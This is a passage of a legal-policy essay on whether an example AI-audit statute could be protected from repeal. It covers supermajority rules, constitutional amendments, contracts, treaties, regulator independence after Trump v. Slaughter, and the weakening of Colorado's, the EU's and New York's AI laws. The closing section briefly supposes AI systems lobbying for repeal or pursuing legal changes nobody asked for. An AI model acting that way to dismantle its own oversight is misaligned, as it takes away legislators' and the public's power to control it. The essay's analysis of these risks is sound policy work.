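Voter approval protects a law only as far as the state's constitution provides. Washington's voters repeatedly passed initiatives requiring a two-thirds vote of the legislature for any tax increase. A bill to end a tax break for banks and spend the money on schools then won a majority in the House but not the required two-thirds, and legislators, teachers and education groups challenged the rule. In *League of Education Voters v. State* (2013), the state's Supreme Court held the rule unconstitutional, 6–3.

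Under Washington's constitution, no bill becomes law unless a majority of the members elected to each house vote for it. The state argued that this was only a minimum, so a statute could require more. The court read the provision as fixing the vote needed for ordinary bills. The constitution's drafters had listed the few actions that needed a larger majority, such as overriding a veto, and tax bills were not among them. The judges added that, under the state's reading, a bare majority could require a 90 per cent vote for any kind of law it disliked, and so prevent it from ever passing.

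California's constitution also requires a majority of each house to pass a bill, yet its courts accept two-thirds and even seven-eighths rules in initiatives. The difference is that these rules give the legislature a power it otherwise lacks, to change an initiative statute without voters' approval. Washington's initiative tried to limit a power the legislature already had, to raise taxes by a simple majority. The California clauses also cover only changes to the initiative that contains them, whereas Washington's rule covered every future tax bill.

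A California appeals court held in 1986 that voters could not use a statute to control how the legislature ran its own proceedings. An initiative statute requiring a two-thirds vote for all future laws on AI would therefore be of doubtful validity even in California.

In Washington, the legislature can amend a voter-approved initiative only by a two-thirds vote for the first two years, and by a simple majority after that. If Washington's voters passed the example Act, its two-thirds rule would add nothing during those two years, because the state constitution already imposes the same threshold, and the rule would probably be void afterwards. If the legislature passed the Act, the rule would probably be void from the start.

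### Amending the state constitution

The Washington court said that supporters of a two-thirds rule should seek a constitutional amendment to change the voting requirement. California did this in 1978 with Proposition 13, an initiative that amended the state constitution to require a two-thirds vote of each house to raise state taxes. The rule is still in force. An amendment could require the same vote for laws that weaken AI audits. In states with no initiative process, an amendment may be the only way to bind the legislature.

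An amendment would also prevent later voters from removing the audits by initiative statute. In California this adds only modest protection, because a simple majority of voters can approve either a statute or an amendment. Sponsors of a repeal would need about 328,000 more signatures than for an initiative statute, or a two-thirds vote in each house to put the repeal on the ballot. An amendment would not protect the audits from federal preemption, which displaces state constitutions as well as state statutes.

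The main drawback of a constitutional amendment is that its mistakes are hard to correct. If an amendment defined "the most capable AI models" by the computing power used to train them, and developers found ways to build equally dangerous models with less, only another statewide vote could fix the definition. A drafter could avoid this by putting only a principle in the constitution, such as a requirement that the state maintain independent audits of the most capable models, and leaving the tests to ordinary law. But a legislature that disliked the audits could then write weak tests, and a court would have to decide whether the result still counted as an audit.

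## What makes an ordinary statute hard to repeal?

Many statutes without an entrenching clause outlast the majority that passed them, because later politicians would lose money, allies or votes by repealing them. A legislature can deliberately deter repeal in this way by signing contracts, joining a treaty, setting up a regulator, or giving people a benefit that they will organise to keep. The next majority can still legally repeal the law, but may decide not to.

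### Formal and practical entrenchment

Levinson and Sachs call these methods functional entrenchment and argue that they are close substitutes for formal entrenchment. They imagine a coalition in Washington that wants strict climate regulation and expects to lose power soon. Courts would refuse to enforce a ban on repealing its statute. But the coalition could create tradable emissions permits, whose owners would then defend the scheme, or give wide powers to a sympathetic agency. Courts would not treat either step as entrenchment, although the purpose is the same. The legal scholar Richard Lazarus recommended similar methods for a real climate statute. He considered a ban on repeal but rejected it, partly because its constitutionality was doubtful and partly because he thought an absolute ban too extreme.

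A law can last without being entrenched. Laws against murder survive because nearly everyone still wants them. Levinson and Sachs use "entrenchment" only for obstacles that stop a present majority from getting its way. If voters came to value AI audits, section 1 of the example Act would be safe from repeal without being entrenched.

Courts object only to formal entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs doubt that this is justified by greater harm, since either kind can protect good policies or bad ones. They find it more persuasive that formal entrenchment is easier to identify. A judge can see at once that section 2 requires a two-thirds vote, but it is much harder to tell whether a labour law entrenches a party. Almost any change to labour law could look suspicious, because strengthening unions tends to help Democrats and weakening them tends to help Republicans, but each change also has ordinary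 policy reasons behind it.

They add that banning only formal entrenchment may lead politicians to pass over a good policy they cannot protect directly and choose a worse one whose beneficiaries will defend it. A carbon tax, for example, has many advantages over tradable permits, but permits create owners who have a reason to oppose repeal.

Practical obstacles leave the next majority legally free, as the gravel in Posner and Vermeule's park does. That is the main objection to treating them like legal entrenchment, but this legal difference is little guide to which kind of protection lasts longer. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, points out that even a constitution restrains powerful people only if enough of them have reasons to uphold it. James Madison feared that written guarantees alone would be "parchment barriers". A two-thirds rule that courts accepted would also need political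 defenders, and an ordinary statute with strong defenders might outlast it.

### Winstar and the price of changing the law

A government can promise to pay compensation if the law changes. The leading American case concerns savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and made home loans. When interest rates rose in the late 1970s and early 1980s, thrifts had to pay depositors more while collecting low fixed rates on old mortgages. About 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. By 1985 the federal fund that insured their deposits held $4.55 billion, but regulators estimated that closing every insolvent thrift would cost $15.8 billion.

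Regulators therefore encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failing thrifts. If a failing thrift owed $100 million and had assets worth $80 million, regulators let the buyer record the missing $20 million as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and count it towards the capital reserves required by law. Few buyers would have wanted the deal without this concession.

In 1989 Congress passed a statute that barred thrifts from counting goodwill in this way. Regulators seized two thrifts that could no longer meet the capital requirements, and a third avoided seizure by raising private money. All three sued the government for breach of contract, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by seven votes to two in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996).

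The government argued that it could not have bargained away Congress's power to change the law, at least not without saying so unmistakably. Justice David Souter, writing for four justices, replied that the contracts did not limit that power. They settled who would bear the loss if the rules changed, much as an insurer covers storm damage without promising to prevent storms. The thrifts still had to obey the 1989 statute, but the government had to pay for breaking its promise. Souter added that making contracts is part of sovereignty, and that a government unable to make such promises would find it harder to make contracts at all.

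The government also argued that a general law passed for the public good cannot make it liable. Souter answered that a private company can escape a contract when a new law makes performance impossible, but only if the parties had assumed that no such law would come. Here the parties had expected the rules to change and had made a bargain about those changes.

Justice Antonin Scalia and two colleagues agreed that the government owed damages but thought Souter's distinction explained little, because almost every contract about future conduct makes a party liable if it fails to perform. In their view, the government had promised in unmistakable terms to regulate these thrifts in a particular way and then broke that promise.

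The thrifts took a long time to win damages. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in a later dispute, counts about 122 related cases, with about 33 still pending in 2006. Courts also awarded less than many claimants wanted. Glendale Federal Bank, one of the three original thrifts, won $909 million at trial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand*, an appeals court set that award aside, rejected the claims for lost profits and restitution as too speculative, and ordered a new calculation based on what the bank had spent in reliance on the promise. Even so, the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, recorded $718 million in expenses for goodwill settlements and litigation in 2005 alone.

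To use this method for the example Act, the government could hire an audit firm for ten years and promise to compensate it if Congress repealed section 1. The promise would have to be explicit, because federal purchasing contracts usually let the government cancel for its own convenience without paying for lost profits. After a repeal, the government would have to pay the firm, but it would owe nothing more, and developers would no longer be audited.

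The prospect of paying damages might not deter legislators from voting for repeal. The *Winstar* awards came from a fund that had taken over the old insurer's obligations, according to the Justice Department's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements*. When no other source is available, a standing federal fund can pay court awards without a new vote in Congress, as Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Judgment Fund Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. A legislator could therefore vote to end the audits, knowing that any damages would come due years later and that nobody would have to cut another programme to pay them.

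Contracts can also work against regulation. Levinson and Sachs quote a warning by Daniel Fischel and Alan Sykes that opponents of regulation could sign contracts to reimburse firms for the cost of future rules. A government eager to attract data centres might promise this to an AI developer. A later legislature could still pass section 1, but it would owe damages to the company it wanted to regulate. The claimants in *Winstar* were also regulated firms, so the precedent applies to this use at least as well as to the first.

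### Treaty commitments

A treaty makes repeal harder by giving foreign governments a reason to object. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik found that in the late 1940s new and fragile democracies tended to support binding human rights obligations, while established democracies and dictatorships tended to oppose them. He concluded that the new governments wanted to protect democracy against opponents at home who might take power later. Similarly, Lazarus suggested linking an American climate statute to international obligations.

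Levinson and Sachs describe a stronger version in banking. In the Basel Accords, central banks, including the US Federal Reserve, agreed on minimum capital requirements for banks. The Fed was already insulated from elected politicians, and the agreement made it harder for the Fed itself to change course.

The most useful treaty for the example Act would probably commit several countries to requiring audits of the most capable models and accepting each other's results. If one country then repealed section 1, its developers might need a separate audit in every foreign market, so some of them would oppose repeal. A treaty that only declared that AI should be safe would not give them this reason to oppose it.

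Even a strong treaty doesn't remove the power to leave. An ordinary statute passed in 2018 repealed the 1972 Act that had let European law prevail in *Factortame*. A treaty also depends on other governments' continued support. If they all came to see audits as a competitive handicap, they could agree to drop the requirement.

### AI regulators after Trump v. Slaughter

Legislators can also protect a policy by handing it to officials whom later politicians cannot easily control. According to an account that Levinson and Sachs cite, Democrats in Congress supported the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 because they expected to lose the presidency in 1948. The Act's procedures would slow a Republican president who tried to undo the New Deal through the agencies. This method works only if the arrangement is harder to undo than the policy itself, a condition that Levinson and Sachs say writers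 often overlook. The condition proved important in 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down one of the main American devices for keeping regulators independent.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, has five members who serve seven-year terms. By statute, the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these faults. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

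Slaughter lost by six votes to three at the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. The majority held that all of this is executive power and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued for the dissenters that the Constitution's text, its history and long practice let Congress limit the grounds for dismissal.

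Dozens of other federal commissions have similar protections, which now appear legally vulnerable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). If Congress created a commission to write audit standards, order developers to comply and fine those who refused, a clause protecting its members from dismissal would almost certainly be invalid. The rest of the law would probably survive, since in earlier cases the Court struck down only the dismissal clause. The audit duty would then remain in the statute, but a president who disliked it could replace the people in charge of it.

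Congress might also find it hard to take back the commission's powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a separate opinion that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced his control over regulation, so Congress might need enough votes to override him. By that reasoning, a federal AI regulator's powers could last longer than its independence.

Roberts distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that merely help Congress legislate, so an auditor that only tested models and reported to Congress might keep its protection from dismissal. That protection would be less certain if the auditor could force developers to hand over their models, because the Court also said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. A drafter could give the testing to a protected body and the penalties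 to a department under the president. The public would then still learn of a dangerous result even if the department did nothing.

The Federal Reserve is a poor model for an AI regulator. On the same day that the Court allowed the president to fire an FTC member, it ruled 5–4 against his attempt to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor in *Trump v. Cook* (Ballotpedia). The Congressional Research Service reads the case as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, gives a narrower account, reporting that the administration had failed to give the governor a chance to argue her case. On either account, a new AI commission could not claim the historical link to the early national banks that the Court has treated as special about the Federal Reserve.

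Congress can still regulate how a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a bare majority for decisions. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a rule requiring four votes would stop the president's party from weakening the audit standards alone, but also from strengthening them alone. If the president dismissed both opposition members, the remaining three could not decide anything.

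Secure funding has a similar limit. A permanent levy on developers would spare the auditor from annual budget disputes, but it would not help if the president appointed a director who left the money unspent.

*Slaughter* concerns only federal officials. An AI regulator's independence depends on the state's constitution and statutes in California or New York, and on whatever protection Parliament chooses to keep in Britain.

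### People who would lose from repeal

Levinson and Sachs's main example of a practically entrenched law is Social Security, the American public pension. Before Congress created it, older Americans were not especially active or powerful in politics. The pensions gave them something to defend and the resources to organise. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, saying that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme. Levinson and Sachs concede that the programme may have lasted simply because people still want pensions, so it is hard to know how much the organising mattered.

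People who receive money from a programme don't always defend it. Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash programme for poor families, appears to have made its recipients less active in politics, and it proved vulnerable to cuts. Researchers attribute this partly to its design, for example because dealings with caseworkers shaped recipients' political attitudes.

Reformers can also weaken the groups that would want the old rules back. Levinson and Sachs cite a case study of American airline deregulation from the political scientist Eric Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk*. According to Patashnik, competition made the industry less united economically and politically, which reduced the pressure to restore the old cartel.

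The example Act would begin with few defenders, because the people it protects would seldom notice its benefits. A drafter could create a lobby for it by licensing private audit firms and paying them from public funds for each audit. The firms would have strong reasons to resist repeal. They would also have reason to defend frequent and expensive audits, even when they found nothing, and to please developers if developers chose which firm to use. A single public auditor might do better work but would have fewer allies. Levinson and Sachs warn about this kind of distortion.

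A statute's durability also depends on how many industries its regulator covers. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued that an agency that regulates a single industry tends to strengthen that industry's influence, while one that covers many industries has to deal with competing interests. If he is right, developers might be content to keep a regulator that supervised only them, because they could expect to influence it. The Act would then stay in force, but it would require less of developers.

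Organised beneficiaries can even get an expiring law extended. Congress wrote the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 to end in 2010. Levinson and Sachs describe them as designed to create political pressure for their extension, which would make a temporary law work much like one that nobody could repeal. An audit law with an end date might be extended in the same way, but only if someone would lose money when it lapsed.

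### Developers that have already paid to comply

Companies that fought a rule sometimes come to prefer it once they have adapted. The political scientist Paul Pierson explains why such rules last by analogy with technology. A system is hard to displace, even if a rival would have been better at the start, when it is expensive to set up, people learn to use it better over time, and it becomes more valuable as others adopt it.

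These effects are weaker for audits than they may seem. Suppose a developer spends $50 million preparing for its first audit and $10 million on each annual audit after that. Repeal would not recover the $50 million, but it would save $10 million a year. The developer therefore has a reason to support repeal unless continued audits are worth at least that much to it.

Established companies might have reasons to keep the Act. Customers or insurers may demand proof of safety, and a public audit may be the cheapest way to provide it. Other countries may require the same tests, so repeal at home would save little. A new rival would also have to find the first $50 million, which gives an established company some protection from competition. This last benefit is awkward for the Act's supporters, because a company that values audits as a barrier to rivals would prefer expensive audits to informative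 ones.

The sponsors can influence some of this. If the auditor used the same tests and reporting formats as foreign regulators, repeal would save companies less. If it changed its requirements every year, companies would have to keep adapting and would have more reason to want the law repealed. But if the tests stayed the same long enough for companies to favor keeping the law, the tests might no longer measure the main dangers.

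### Predicting which laws will last

Ordinary American law is hard to change even when most people want to change it. Martin Gilens, a political scientist, estimated in 2012 that a policy change supported by three-quarters of Americans had only a 39 per cent chance of becoming law. This resistance to change would help protect section 1 once it was in force. But the estimate covers policy changes in general, so the same resistance could also prevent Congress from passing section 1 or from updating the audits later.

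Predicting the fate of a particular statute is much harder. Levinson and Sachs wrote in 2015 that social scientists had nothing like a reliable model for this and could do little more than list factors that might affect whether the 2010 health care law or that year's financial reforms would become entrenched. Case studies suggested that small differences in design and circumstances often decided the outcome.

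Such research can therefore help a drafter choose between designs, but it can't show how likely an AI law is to survive. Pensioners also had decades to organise around Social Security, while a market for AI audits might not have that long to develop before a new kind of model or a new group of leading companies changed who gained and lost from the law.

### When the statute survives but the audits stop

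An administration that wants to stop the audits without repealing section 1 can decline to enforce it. In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court repeated that the executive branch decides "how to prioritize and how aggressively to pursue legal actions". That decision needs no vote, and the next administration can reverse it just as easily. The sponsors could reduce this risk by also letting state governments, or people harmed by an unaudited model, sue developers.

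Vacancies can have the same effect. The Congressional Research Service points out that if a commission needs a quorum, the Senate can stop it from acting by refusing to confirm new members. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably do the same by dismissing current members. The quorum rule, which keeps a small group from weakening the audits, would then also prevent the commission from enforcing them. The Independent Payment Advisory Board went almost eight years without a member.

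The example Act has no provision for a loss of funding. Section 1 requires developers to use a publicly funded auditor, so if the legislature removes the money, no developer can comply. A court might excuse them all, in which case the budget cut would have the same practical effect as a repeal.

The sponsors could prevent this by barring developers from releasing any of the most capable models until the auditor has finished its work. Developers would then lose money whenever the auditor lacked staff, so they would have a reason to lobby for its budget. They would also press the auditor to work quickly and ask little of them. If the auditor ran out of money anyway and releases stopped, the legislature might find it easier to repeal section 1 than to pay for the audits.

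## How well have AI statutes survived so far?

Several of the first major AI laws lost much of their force before anyone had to obey them. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect. The European Union postponed central duties in its AI Act six days before they were due to apply, and New York softened its law on the most capable models before it took effect. All three made these changes through ordinary lawmaking procedures. Three prominent cases over two years cannot establish how often AI laws fail, but they suggest that these laws are especially vulnerable between passage and their start date.

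### Colorado's AI Act, 2024 to 2026

Colorado's Act concerned discrimination, not catastrophic accidents. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide things like who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official bill record, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a business could show such care partly by running a risk management programme, assessing the impact of each system and reviewing it every year. These checks were the Act's nearest equivalent to section 1 of the example Act, although companies would have carried them out themselves.

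On 8 May 2024 the House passed the bill by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it "with reservations" on 17 May, The Sum & Substance reported in *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The Hill quoted his letter urging the sponsors to "significantly improve on this before it takes effect". The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

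Less than a month later, and some 20 months before the Act was due to apply, three officials promised in an open letter to revise it: Polis, who had signed it; Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would enforce it; and Senator Robert Rodriguez, its main sponsor (State of Colorado, 2024). They cited local firms' fears about its cost. They proposed to narrow its definition of AI and to replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact.

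They took almost two years to do so. An amending bill failed in the regular session of 2025, and Representative Brianna Titone, another of the Act's sponsors, filibustered a last attempt to delay the Act. Polis put the subject before a special session that August. *Colorado’s AI Act* (Simon, 2025) cites an Axios Denver analysis of state records, which found that more than 100 companies and organisations had hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's new bill. A deal collapsed over how far AI developers and users should be liable for each other's part in discrimination. Rodriguez then cut his 13-page rewrite to a single change, moving the start date to 30 June 2026.

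Simon said the outcome proved the Act's resilience and predicted that wholesale change would soon be practically impossible. The legislature repealed the Act within nine months. Simon had interpreted the failure to agree on amendments as support for the Act, but many legislators who voted for the delay wanted more time to change it.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block the Act. The company argued, among other things, that the Act violated free speech by pushing developers towards the state's views on contested subjects such as racial justice. The federal government joined the case on 24 April. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out the government's main objection, that the Act made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempted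 discrimination meant to advance diversity. Weiser agreed to pause enforcement, also on 24 April, and a judge approved the pause on 27 April without ruling on whether the Act was constitutional.

By then a working group that Polis had formed, with members from technology, business, labour and law, had drafted a replacement. Rodriguez introduced it on 1 May as Senate Bill 189. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the House passed the bill by 57 votes to 6 on 9 May. The Senate gave final approval by 34 to 1 on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later.

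The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), attributes the change partly to industry pressure and partly to xAI's lawsuit. The lawsuit may have added urgency but can't have started the process, because xAI sued only three weeks before the bill was introduced, and one legislator complained that the bill had taken six months to produce.

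### What Colorado dropped and kept

The new law dropped the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk management programmes. Companies no longer have to tell the attorney general about discrimination they discover. They must still tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. After an adverse decision, they must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

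Lawyers disagree about how much of the original act survived. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the new law significantly narrower. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that it is "far from gutting" the old protections. Goodwin notes that the law removes exemptions for banks and credit unions and covers systems that have less influence on a decision. It also stops developers and their customers from shifting liability for discrimination to each other by contract, which may lead both to test their systems anyway.

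Both descriptions are fair, because the law covers more decisions but requires less of the companies that make them. It mainly removed checks designed to find problems before they harmed anyone. Rights to an explanation and an appeal are a reasonable substitute when the harm is a rejected loan application, but they would be a poor one for section 1 of the example Act, because an appeal cannot undo a disaster.

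The replacement has not taken effect either. It is due to start on 1 January 2027, and both sides are still trying to change its requirements. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies have at least 12 months to comply after the attorney general publishes final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

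The court order may delay enforcement further. It also covers any law that replaced the Act in the same session, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). The order bars Weiser from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine expected xAI to make that request by 11 June. But the 28-day deadline for the request appears to run from the adoption of final rules, and the docket showed no request by mid-November. Companies could therefore break the new law in early 2027 without facing a penalty from the state.

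### Would a supermajority rule have saved the Act?

Even if the Act had contained an enforceable version of sections 2 and 3 of the example Act, the votes suggest that a two-thirds requirement would not have stopped the repeal, and neither would the higher thresholds that protect some voter-approved laws in Arizona and California. The table measures the two higher thresholds against all of Colorado's 65 representatives and 35 senators, because Arizona and California also count all members.

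| Vote | House | Senate | Two-thirds of those voting | Three-quarters of all members | Seven-eighths of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, May 2024 | 41–22 | 28–7 | House 1 short | House 8 short | House 16 short, Senate 3 short |
| Delay, August 2025 | 48–14 | 29–3 | Met | House 1 short | House 9 short, Senate 2 short |
| Repeal, May 2026 | 57–6 | 34–1 | Met | Met | Met, with no House votes to spare |

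The House figures for the delay come from The Colorado Sun (2025) and the Senate figures from the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025).

A supermajority rule would have blocked the delay more easily than the repeal. A seven-eighths rule would have blocked the delay, and the Act would have applied from February 2026. A three-quarters rule would have blocked it by one vote, although three representatives did not vote and the delay's sponsors might have persuaded one of them. The original Act fell one House vote short of two-thirds, so under Rappaport and McGinnis's symmetry principle, its sponsors could have passed it but not entrenched it.

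But the legislators cast these votes under simple majority rule and might have voted differently under another rule. According to The Colorado Sun (2026), Representative Javier Mabrey thought the replacement did "nowhere near enough" but supported it because he preferred some regulation to none. If repeal had needed a two-thirds majority, he and others who shared his view could have tried to keep the stronger Act by voting no.

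To block a two-thirds vote, the Act's defenders would have needed 22 of the 63 representatives who voted. The best available measure of its committed defenders is the vote on the 2025 delay, which 12 House Democrats opposed. That is too few to block a two-thirds vote but enough to block a seven-eighths vote. Even some of those defenders later gave way. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists as sponsors Titone and two of the three senators who had opposed the delay.

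The sponsors of Colorado's Act would probably also have needed to amend the state constitution to set such a threshold, because the legislature can change even voter-approved statutes by simple majority.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties on high-risk systems were not due to apply until 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to digital laws, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The part on AI became known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

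It went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, as the AI Act had. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal in early May 2026, so Parliament needed only one reading. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. After the Council approved it, the Official Journal of the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 24 July, and the changes took effect on 27 July.

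According to a Council statement that the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) republished in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), duties on stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those on systems built into products begin on 2 August 2028. Member states have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under supervision. The Omnibus also takes machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope and lets the Commission write separate safety requirements for it.

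The same regulation made the AI Act stricter in one respect. From December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe links the ban on non-consensual images to a scandal involving Grok.

The Council's statement mentions no delay to the Act's duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These duties are closer to section 1 of the example Act than the postponed duties are. They had already begun to apply in August 2025, so stopping them would have meant relieving companies of work they were already doing.

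A two-thirds rule would have stopped the Omnibus in Parliament only if abstentions counted towards the total. Supporters made up 88 per cent of those who voted for or against, but just under 65 per cent with abstentions included, which is 13 votes short of two-thirds. Section 2 of the example Act refers to "members voting", which does not make clear whether abstentions count. In the Council, most laws already need a supermajority of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. That rule made both the AI Act and the Omnibus harder to pass, so it did not favour the older law.

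### Pressure in both directions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which regulates the most capable AI models, in June 2025. The original text barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology companies lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it early in 2026. The amended Act drops the bar on release and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

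An entrenching clause would probably not have helped the RAISE Act's sponsors. Hochul could have vetoed the bill, and she would have had more reason to do so if amending it later required two-thirds of each chamber. Section 2 of the example Act protects a statute only once it is law, but New York's sponsors made their main concessions to get the governor's signature.

California's SB 53, a model for the amended RAISE Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI, one of those developers, asked the state to strengthen the law. OpenAI may have wanted to burden its rivals, or hoped that a stronger state law would become the national standard. The request therefore shows that a regulated company will sometimes support stricter rules, but not that it would defend rules that hurt its business.

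Some state laws have also survived challenges in court. Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools by a nearly unanimous vote, and xAI sued days before the ban was due to take effect. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a judge refused for a second time to suspend the law. The judge found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, and that xAI would have sued sooner if it had truly feared irreparable harm. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that a court refused to suspend a California law on disclosing AI training data, and that xAI appealed. Neither refusal settles whether the law is valid.

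Goodwin sees a wider shift from comprehensive AI laws to rules against specific harms. The Omnibus fits that description, since it postponed broad duties on high-risk systems and added a ban on one kind of abuse with identifiable victims. Supporters of the example Act could not point to such victims.

### Federal preemption

Federal law can also override a state AI law without any vote in the state. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, including state constitutions. Congress can expressly preempt state rules. Courts also find preemption if federal regulation leaves no room for state rules, if a company can't obey both, or if the state rule obstructs the purpose of the federal one.

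If a state had passed the example Act, a federal statute on AI audits could make section 1 unenforceable. Sections 2 and 3 would not prevent this because they restrict only the state's own legislature. But section 1 would not be repealed, and the state could normally enforce it again if Congress later repealed the federal statute.

The federal statute must itself be valid. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting. The Court held that Congress can regulate private parties but cannot order states to pass or not to pass laws. A federal ban on state AI laws would therefore be more likely to be upheld if it gave developers a right to operate free of certain state rules. The Court read the federal law that ended state control of air fares as giving airlines such a right.

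A president cannot preempt state law just by issuing an executive order. President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to an international court's judgment, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that his instruction did not bind Texas because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. An order can, however, direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws, tell agencies to use powers they already have, and attach conditions to federal grants where Congress allows this.

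President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws led to a Justice Department task force to challenge them, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Such pressure can matter even when no court rules against a state. In Colorado, Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement on the day the federal government joined the case, though xAI had already sued and he had promised in 2024 to help revise the Act.

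Congress has so far been less willing to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Polis had supported a ten-year moratorium, even though it threatened a law he had signed. The White House published a framework for federal legislation in March 2026, and a draft bill in June proposed preempting state AI laws for three years. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that an administration proposal in July still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state repealed it.

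As of early December 2026, Congress appears to have enacted none of these proposals. Any bill it does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A three-year limit might not keep preemption temporary. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. A similar preemption of state AI laws could outlast the models that legislators had in mind when they wrote those laws.

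### Who asked for the changes

In Colorado, technology companies and trade groups pressed hardest for change, and the governor shared many of their concerns. But labour and consumer groups helped negotiate the replacement, and one of their coalitions called it "a good first step". In Europe the push came largely from governments. The Council traces the Omnibus to a call by national leaders in 2024 for a "simplification revolution", which followed two reports on the EU's economy and competitiveness. In New York the governor demanded the amendments. The campaign for federal preemption has come mainly from the Trump administration, with support from parts of the industry.

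There is no public evidence that AI systems brought about any of these changes. The Colorado senator Julie Gonzales said during the 2025 special session that legislators had felt "the stunning brunt of AI leverage", but human lobbyists were applying that pressure. AI systems may still have had some unrecorded influence. Lobbyists generally have to disclose their clients and spending, but not whether they used a chatbot to draft amendments or come up with arguments.

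## Would entrenchment stop a repeal driven by AI systems?

Entrenchment probably would not stop such a repeal by itself. At Westminster and in Congress, a later majority could disregard section 2 of the example Act, whether or not AI systems had persuaded it to. Where a two-thirds rule does bind, it can stop a repeal that AI systems have pushed to a narrow majority, but not one they have made widely popular.

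Companies could use AI systems to lobby for a repeal, legislators could rely on them for advice and drafting, or the systems could pursue changes that nobody asked for. Researchers have measured how well AI persuades people and how often legislators use it, but claims about AI systems with political aims of their own are still forecasts.

### Companies that lobby with AI

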